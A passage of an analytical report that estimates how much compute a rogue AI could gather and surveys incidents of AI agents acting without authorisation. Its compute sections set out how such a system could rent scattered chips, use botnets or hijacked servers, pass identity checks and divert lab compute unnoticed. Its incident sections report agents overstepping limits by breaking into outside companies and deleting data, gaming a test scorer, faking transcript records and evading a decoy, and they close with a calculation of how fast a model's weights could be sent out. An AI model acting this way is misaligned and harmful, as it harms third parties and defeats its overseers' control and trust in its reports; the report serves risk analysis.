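Ornn's figures for gpt-oss-120b allow a comparison with data-centre chips. The model uses about five billion of its parameters for each token, slightly more than Gemma's roughly four billion. In September 2026, running it on an H100 cost $0.27 per million output tokens if the chip was always fully busy, and $0.64 under more realistic conditions. An H100 rented for about $2.62 an hour at the time, so these costs imply an output of between 1,100 and 2,700 tokens a second.

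The whole Kimwolf botnet would therefore have matched 17 to 41 H100s, or two to five servers. Renting that much compute would cost $400,000 to $1 million a year. A real botnet would do worse, because the estimate assumes that every device is switched on, that none drops out of its group, and that home internet connections work as well as the researchers' own network.

The boxes would be even less suited to long tasks than the total suggests. Each group would write about 34,000 tokens a day, and an agent that had to keep rereading its notes would spend much of its time doing so. A rogue system with 1.8 million devices would probably do better to use them for fraud or to sell attacks to other criminals, then rent better chips with the proceeds. The boxes are more useful for hiding, because a copy that survives on devices in people's homes can start again after the police have shut down the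 rented servers.

### Hijacked GPU servers

Machines with data-centre chips are much more valuable, and criminals have hijacked them on a large scale. In March 2024, Oligo, an Israeli security company, described a campaign against servers running Ray, a program many companies use to spread AI work across several machines. The attackers had been active for at least seven months and got into hundreds of groups of servers. Oligo valued the machines and computing power that might have been affected at almost $1 billion. In November 2025 it reported a second campaign, in which the attackers' software spread by itself from one group of servers to others.

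If the whole $1 billion had been AI chips, at an illustrative price of $40,000 each including a share of the server, the attackers could have reached 25,000 chips, six times as many as $100 million a year would rent. The 25,000 figure is a very generous upper limit, because Oligo's figure covers machines that might have been affected, some of the value was surely in other hardware, and the owners were using the machines themselves.

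The criminals mostly wanted to mine cryptocurrency, and their mining is a fairly good guide to how long a hijacked chip can go unnoticed. Some of it went on for months, even though mining uses a lot of electricity and slows down the owner's own work. An AI agent would use the chips in much the same way, but a miner loses little when an owner cleans one machine, while a model spread over eight chips stops working if it loses any of them.

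A rogue system that was very good at hacking could in principle take far more compute than human gangs have. Past cases don't show an upper limit, because no gang has needed tens of thousands of AI chips at once. But owners would quickly notice if they lost that many, since a company that pays millions of dollars a month for chips tends to check how they are being used.

### Training a new model

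An H100 can theoretically do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice it might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 4,200 H100s, which rent for $100 million a year, would do about 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from early 2026. The rented chips could perform that many operations in about 40 days, at a cost of $11 million. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a closed model from 2025, is 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take the same chips nine and a half years.

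The outsider would not train for nine and a half years, because methods keep improving. If the cost of reaching a given standard falls fourfold a year, as in the estimate Ord cites for GPT-4, the outsider would reach Grok 4's standard soonest by waiting about 22 months and then training for nine months, which is just over two and a half years in all. By then the large compute holders would be far ahead.

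These times also assume that the chips sit close together on a very fast network. Chips have to exchange results constantly during training, and 520 servers scattered among dozens of sellers couldn't do this at close to full speed. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports Elon Musk as saying that in late 2026 chip prices were falling for groups smaller than about 5,000 and rising for large, well-connected groups. He rents out such groups himself, so he isn't a neutral source. If he is right, scattered chips for running agents are becoming cheaper, but the well-connected groups needed for training are not.

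Spending 40 days to reproduce Kimi K2.5 would also be pointless for the most part, since anyone can download it. Training a downloaded model further makes more sense, and an outsider with a few thousand chips might attempt something like Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3. During the weeks of training, the chips would not be running agents or earning money.

### Checks on who rents chips

The large holders could refuse a suspicious customer or switch off the machines the customer rents. The five biggest alone own 71% of the chips. Large holders also charge more. IntuitionLabs gives median H100 prices of $7.89 an hour at the largest cloud companies and $4.17 at specialist ones. A careful outsider would therefore go to smaller sellers for both price and privacy.

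Identity checks among smaller sellers seem patchy. Another participant in the debate about rogue AI said he had rented three servers with eight H100s each in one week, without anyone checking who he was. Those servers would be enough to run three quantised copies of GLM-5.2. One customer's experience doesn't show how common this is, and the rules may have changed since.

Checks are becoming stricter because the US government wants to keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese companies, many of which rent them abroad. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to customers from outside China, and it has cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Providers in Southeast Asia that want to become partners also have to install software that tracks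 their chips. The US announced in November 2026 that it would restrict data centres anywhere that give Chinese firms remote access to chips they aren't allowed to buy, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

These rules could help against a rogue AI, because sellers have to identify customers to know whether they are Chinese. But the rules don't require sellers to check that a person runs the company, so a system with a human helper and a registered business in an approved country might pass. The rules may also make some sellers less careful. Data centre operators in Singapore and Taiwan who had counted on Chinese customers were looking for new ones in November, and a company with empty servers and debts has a reason to vet new customers less closely.

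The experience with China also shows that a government can expect export controls to raise the price of chips, but not to stop determined buyers. The White House says Moonshot used advanced chips through a data centre in Thailand. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, almost five times as much. A similar price increase would cut the outsider's 4,200 chips to about 900. That would hurt a system trying to grow but wouldn't stop one that needs only a few servers.

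### Older chips and small sellers

People who doubt that governments could cut off a rogue system point to how many chips are already in circulation. At the end of 2025, about four million H100-equivalents belonged to owners other than the largest ones and the Chinese companies. A rogue fleet of 4,200 would be about one in a thousand of these, so it could be supplied even if sellers withheld the other 99.9%. Only a few careless data-centre companies would need to rent to it, and Liquid Compute, a start-up that tracks rental prices, follows more than 200.

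Older chips also remain useful. Nvidia announced the A100 in 2020, but running gpt-oss-120b on it at full use costs $0.12 per million tokens, less than half as much as on the H100. The exact ratio is unreliable because, as Ornn notes, the measurements come from different set-ups. Demand for these chips was still strong enough to raise the share under rental from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026. Tracking systems that come with new chips won't detect a rogue system running on chips this old.

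Gaming cards are another way around the checks, because shops sell them to anyone. Chinese firms bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for the chips they couldn't get. These cards have much less memory than data-centre chips, so they suit smaller models best.

Electricity use wouldn't reveal a scattered fleet either. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch says a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so the 4,200 chips would need about six megawatts. Epoch generally tracks only data centres planned to reach around 100 megawatts, and it says smaller ones are harder to find. If the chips were divided among 50 sellers, each group would look like an ordinary small customer.

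Investigators could still detect the fleet. The system has to pay dozens of companies every month, and somebody has to turn stolen money into payments those companies will accept. A seller can usually see who pays, how much data goes in and out, and how heavily the chips are used, even if it can't see what they are computing. Once investigators find one group of chips, the payments and traffic may lead them to others. Running as separate cells would make this harder, but the cells couldn't work on the same problem unless they could communicate safely.

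Losing a machine to a rental provider, rather than to the police, would also be disruptive. The consultancy rented its server at half price on terms that let the provider reclaim it, and the provider did so within minutes of the last test. The consultancy had needed five attempts to get the model running stably, each with 10 to 15 minutes of loading. A rogue system on the cheapest rentals would have to repeat this setup many times, though it could automate most of the work.

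### A range for each source of compute

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Share of chips sold by end of 2025 | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person spending $100,000 a year | 2 to 4 | Under 0.001% | A small model is good enough for what he wants |
| A gang spending $10 million a year | 170 to 420 | 0.001% to 0.002% | No seller looks closely at the money |
| A system spending $100 million a year | 1,700 to 4,200 | 0.01% to 0.02% | It can earn as much as LockBit and spend it all on chips |
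| A state or an extraordinary thief spending $1 billion a year | 17,000 to 42,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% | So large a buyer neither raises prices nor attracts attention |
| Every device in Kimwolf | 17 to 41 | Under 0.001% | All the devices stay online and under control |
| Hijacked GPU servers | Perhaps hundreds to 25,000 | Up to 0.1% | The owners don't take their machines back |

A budget of $1 billion is conceivable. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. But that was a single theft attributed to a state, and a fleet of this size needs $1 billion every year.

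The hijacking estimate is by far the weakest. The rental estimates follow from prices and budgets that people can check, but the number of servers a very capable hacker could keep control of depends on how good future models are and how fast the servers' owners respond. If rogue AI turns out to have far more compute than estimated, the most likely reason is that the hijacking estimate was too low.

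A system inside a large laboratory could get the same amount much more easily. OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a rogue deployment there could match the whole $100 million fleet by diverting between 0.1% and 0.25% of them. It wouldn't need to earn money, pass an identity check or move a large file, and the chips might already be running the company's best model. It would have to hide from the people who manage the chips, but a discrepancy that small could be hard to spot.

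## Where unauthorised AI behaviour has been observed so far

In nearly all the well-documented cases of AI agents taking serious actions that nobody had asked for, the models belonged to large compute holders. Outsiders have used AI in many attacks, some of them with open-weight models, but in the known cases a person intended the attack. This is evidence against the expectation that rogue AI will start with small actors outside the large compute holders, but it is weaker than it first appears, because large companies keep records of what their agents do and outsiders mostly don't.

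### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes that were meant to stop them from reaching the internet or contacting one another.

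METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three researchers prepared during six days at OpenAI's offices, found that about 1,200 sandboxed agents had communicated through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

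The agents reached the internet on 8 July and found passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and copied four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level control over several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first getting into one server.

### Cheating on a test

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, because the flaw that the agent has to use doesn't allow an attack. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scorer. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the hidden text they had to submit for any task, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained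 the text improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked part of the record so that they seemed to run one command while running another. In the cases METR examined, they did this to mislead the scorer, and the fakes were small trials.

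An agent that wanted to survive wouldn't volunteer for an experiment likely to end its own run, so the volunteering is fairly good evidence that the agents weren't seeking independence. But they organised themselves, broke into another company and falsified records, all of which would help a system that was seeking independence.

OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigation covered, could remove non-public information from the report, and kept its own safeguards and response out of scope. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the researchers.

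### Twelve days before OpenAI made the connection

The attack had slowed before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the main coordinators, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, 12 days after they had reached the internet.

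An alarm about a different intrusion led to this discovery. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research computing. Some of them ran on another internal model and got in with keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. By 23 July it had reported that the research model and related models were shut down, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

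The computer scientist Stuart Russell said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI describes administrator control of a cluster in its research environment. That is serious, but the cluster may be a small part of the computing hardware the company uses.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to prevent the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report describes signals that the company missed or didn't act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they let it continue. A week later, agents overloaded the shared service until it stopped working. After finding that agents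 had taken control of the service, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response hadn't yet understood that the agents were communicating.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then checked about 481 million transcripts from tests and training for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The company found no other incident as serious.

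All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In each run, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How it regarded its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept insisting that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence |
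| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort the task | Anthropic hasn't yet analysed this in depth |

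Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had often said that its targets were simulated, but it later withdrew this explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

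Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it needed to open an email account. A model can therefore start looking for money while doing an ordinary task, without seeking independence. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts to coordinate or escape oversight. This is the company's own assessment, but METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and transcripts.

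The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the original search. Dividing by 481 million runs instead gives a far lower rate, but most of those runs probably gave Claude no way onto the internet. Even one in 23,500 isn't very reassuring for a company that runs agents on this scale, because a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins if the rate held.

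### Other companies and a government institute

Google and Meta have had similar cases, although less is public about them. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that in May 2026 a Gemini model got onto the internet through a badly configured sandbox and entered three companies' systems. Meta disclosed that its models had escaped containment during tests, according to AI Central's *Agents Attack*.

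An earlier case at Alibaba looks a little more like a search for resources. In December 2025, researchers working on the company's ROME agent reported that it had tried, without permission, to mine cryptocurrency and open connections to outside machines, according to Hindustan Times. ROME used the architecture of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, so such behaviour isn't limited to closed American models.

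Some other cases had little to do with hacking. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). In November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

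AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests of the laboratories' models. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one case in which an agent invented identities to plant malware. These cases were only partly outside the laboratories' control, because AISI set the tasks and ran the tests, but the models were closed and their developers still controlled the weights.

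A small research firm, Trajectory Labs, caused a comparable incident in October. It told agents to get the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark that the problems supposedly came from. In three hours, they sent Epoch's staff 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up. When Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and got back to the real one. The firm said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

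Someone with few chips can therefore set off this kind of behaviour by renting access to a leading model.

### What outsiders have done with AI

Most recorded cases outside the largest compute holders involve people using AI for crime or espionage. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. The malware prompted an open-weight Qwen model on Hugging Face's service to write commands, then ran them to collect information and documents. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. LameHug had no aims of its own and depended on a company's servers for its commands.

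A month later, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known ransomware to use AI. It used OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to write its scripts. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built PromptLock as a prototype for a study and uploaded it to a malware-scanning site, so one of the best-known cases outside the largest compute holders was not a crime.

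Newer malware is harder to cut off from the models it uses. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before it chooses its next action. It can keep running without one of these services, so a single provider can't stop it by blocking its requests. But it still relies on companies to run the models, and it behaves as its creators designed it to.

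Criminals sell access to models that will help with fraud and malware. WormGPT, which appeared on criminal forums in 2023, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and further trained on material about malware. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found services with the same name running on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and on xAI's Grok. The Grok version seems to have been an ordinary hosted model with instructions to ignore its rules. Some of these services may therefore depend more on the large companies than their advertisements suggest.

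The most autonomous outside attacks come closer to rogue behaviour. In July 2026, suspected Chinese-linked hackers used open-source agent software against Taiwan's government. Over four days, up to eight agents at a time mapped 21 government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. AI Central reports that after succeeding against the main targets, the agents moved on by themselves to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Although the agent software was open source, the models behind it may not have been open-weight. The hackers presumably welcomed the additional targets, so the agents exceeded their instructions only in a weak sense.

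Help Net Security reports that the agent caught by Symantec's decoy had an unsupervised mode, which its operators called "Skynet". The decoy didn't run that mode, so the episode doesn't show how well it works. AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that the FBI warned in November about hackers who use ARTEX, an open-source framework that automates much of an intrusion. In both cases, people are directing the AI.

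In November 2025, Anthropic reported an AI-run espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude, a closed model, through Anthropic's own service, so Anthropic could see what the group was doing and ban its accounts. The campaign therefore doesn't belong with the open-weight cases, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of what outsiders can do.

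### No known case of a rogue system living on its own

News coverage up to December 2026 doesn't appear to document any rogue AI that ran on open or stolen weights and kept itself going without a human operator. Models have copied themselves between machines in laboratories, but in May the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism, said that as far as he knew nobody had done this "in the wild" with a locally run language model. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) counted breaking into systems and breaking out of sandboxes as having already happened, but full escape as still hypothetical.

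After Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority had outages in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. But he also said he was 98% certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

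### Who would notice an outside case

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them. Someone who runs a downloaded model in a rented data centre may keep no records, and has no reason to publish embarrassing ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the same point about misuse. Anthropic could report that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because they had accessed it through Anthropic's own service.

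Publicity also affects the number of reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, the highest rate it had recorded. Companies had just begun searching old transcripts and journalists were looking for more cases, so some of the increase probably came from better reporting.

Suppose that the public would hear about one in ten rogue systems originating outside the largest compute holders (an invented figure). If there had been ten such systems, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. If there had been 30, it would be about 4%. On that assumption, the lack of reports would be decent evidence against dozens of such systems, but very weak evidence against a few.

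The lack of known cases is better evidence against large rogue AI systems than against small ones. A system that spread to thousands of machines would give people thousands of chances to find a copy, and security companies regularly discover botnets of that size. A small system that hid on two rented servers and did little harm could easily go unnoticed, though it would also be much less of a threat.

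Some of the imbalance reflects real differences in risk. The large holders have better models, run far more agents, and sometimes switch off safeguards and ask those agents to break into systems. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments, while a rogue system spending $100 million a year on chips could run about 11,000 by the earlier estimate. Even if agents were equally likely to misbehave everywhere, most misbehaviour would still happen at the large holders, and more thorough reporting from elsewhere wouldn't change that.

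Hacking tests are a special case, though, because the company has already asked the agent to break into a practice target, and the agent only has to pick the wrong one. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its four incidents are therefore weaker evidence about everyday work than their severity suggests. The false murder tip and the email scripts are milder, but harder to attribute to what the agent was asked to do.

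### Whether the holders' systems stay under control

For several days in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents pursued an attack that nobody at the company wanted or knew about. The optimist's assumption that the large compute holders' own AI systems stay under control was therefore false at that time, taken literally. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the incident the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that they did things that would be a serious felony for a human.

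One reasonable ground for optimism is that the compute holders found these events and ended them. OpenAI began containing its agents the same day it connected them to the attack. Because it owned the machines, it could shut down every copy of the model, which would be impossible with an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of what went wrong, let outsiders investigate, and tightened their controls. OpenAI also paused some training. Both companies say the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked most of this behaviour.

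The reply is weaker on detection. Hugging Face cut off the agents a week before OpenAI knew they were responsible. Anthropic's incidents were found in searches of old transcripts, in one case about seven months later, so the company seems not to have stopped any of those runs in progress. Better monitoring should help, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch these behaviours. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

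In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. The simulation may not predict what these models would do on the real internet.

More capable agents could do much more damage before anyone noticed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet. This is one person's forecast, and he made it while arguing for slower development. But it describes a rogue system that starts inside a large compute holder and spreads to millions of other people's machines.

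So far, the holders have regained control before anything irreversible happened, in large part because the agents were trying to pass tests. Nothing suggests that they tried to copy their own weights or could read the file that held them. If they had tried to copy a two-terabyte weights file and been able to read it, an upload speed of about two megabytes a second would have been enough to send it out in the 12 days before OpenAI made the connection.
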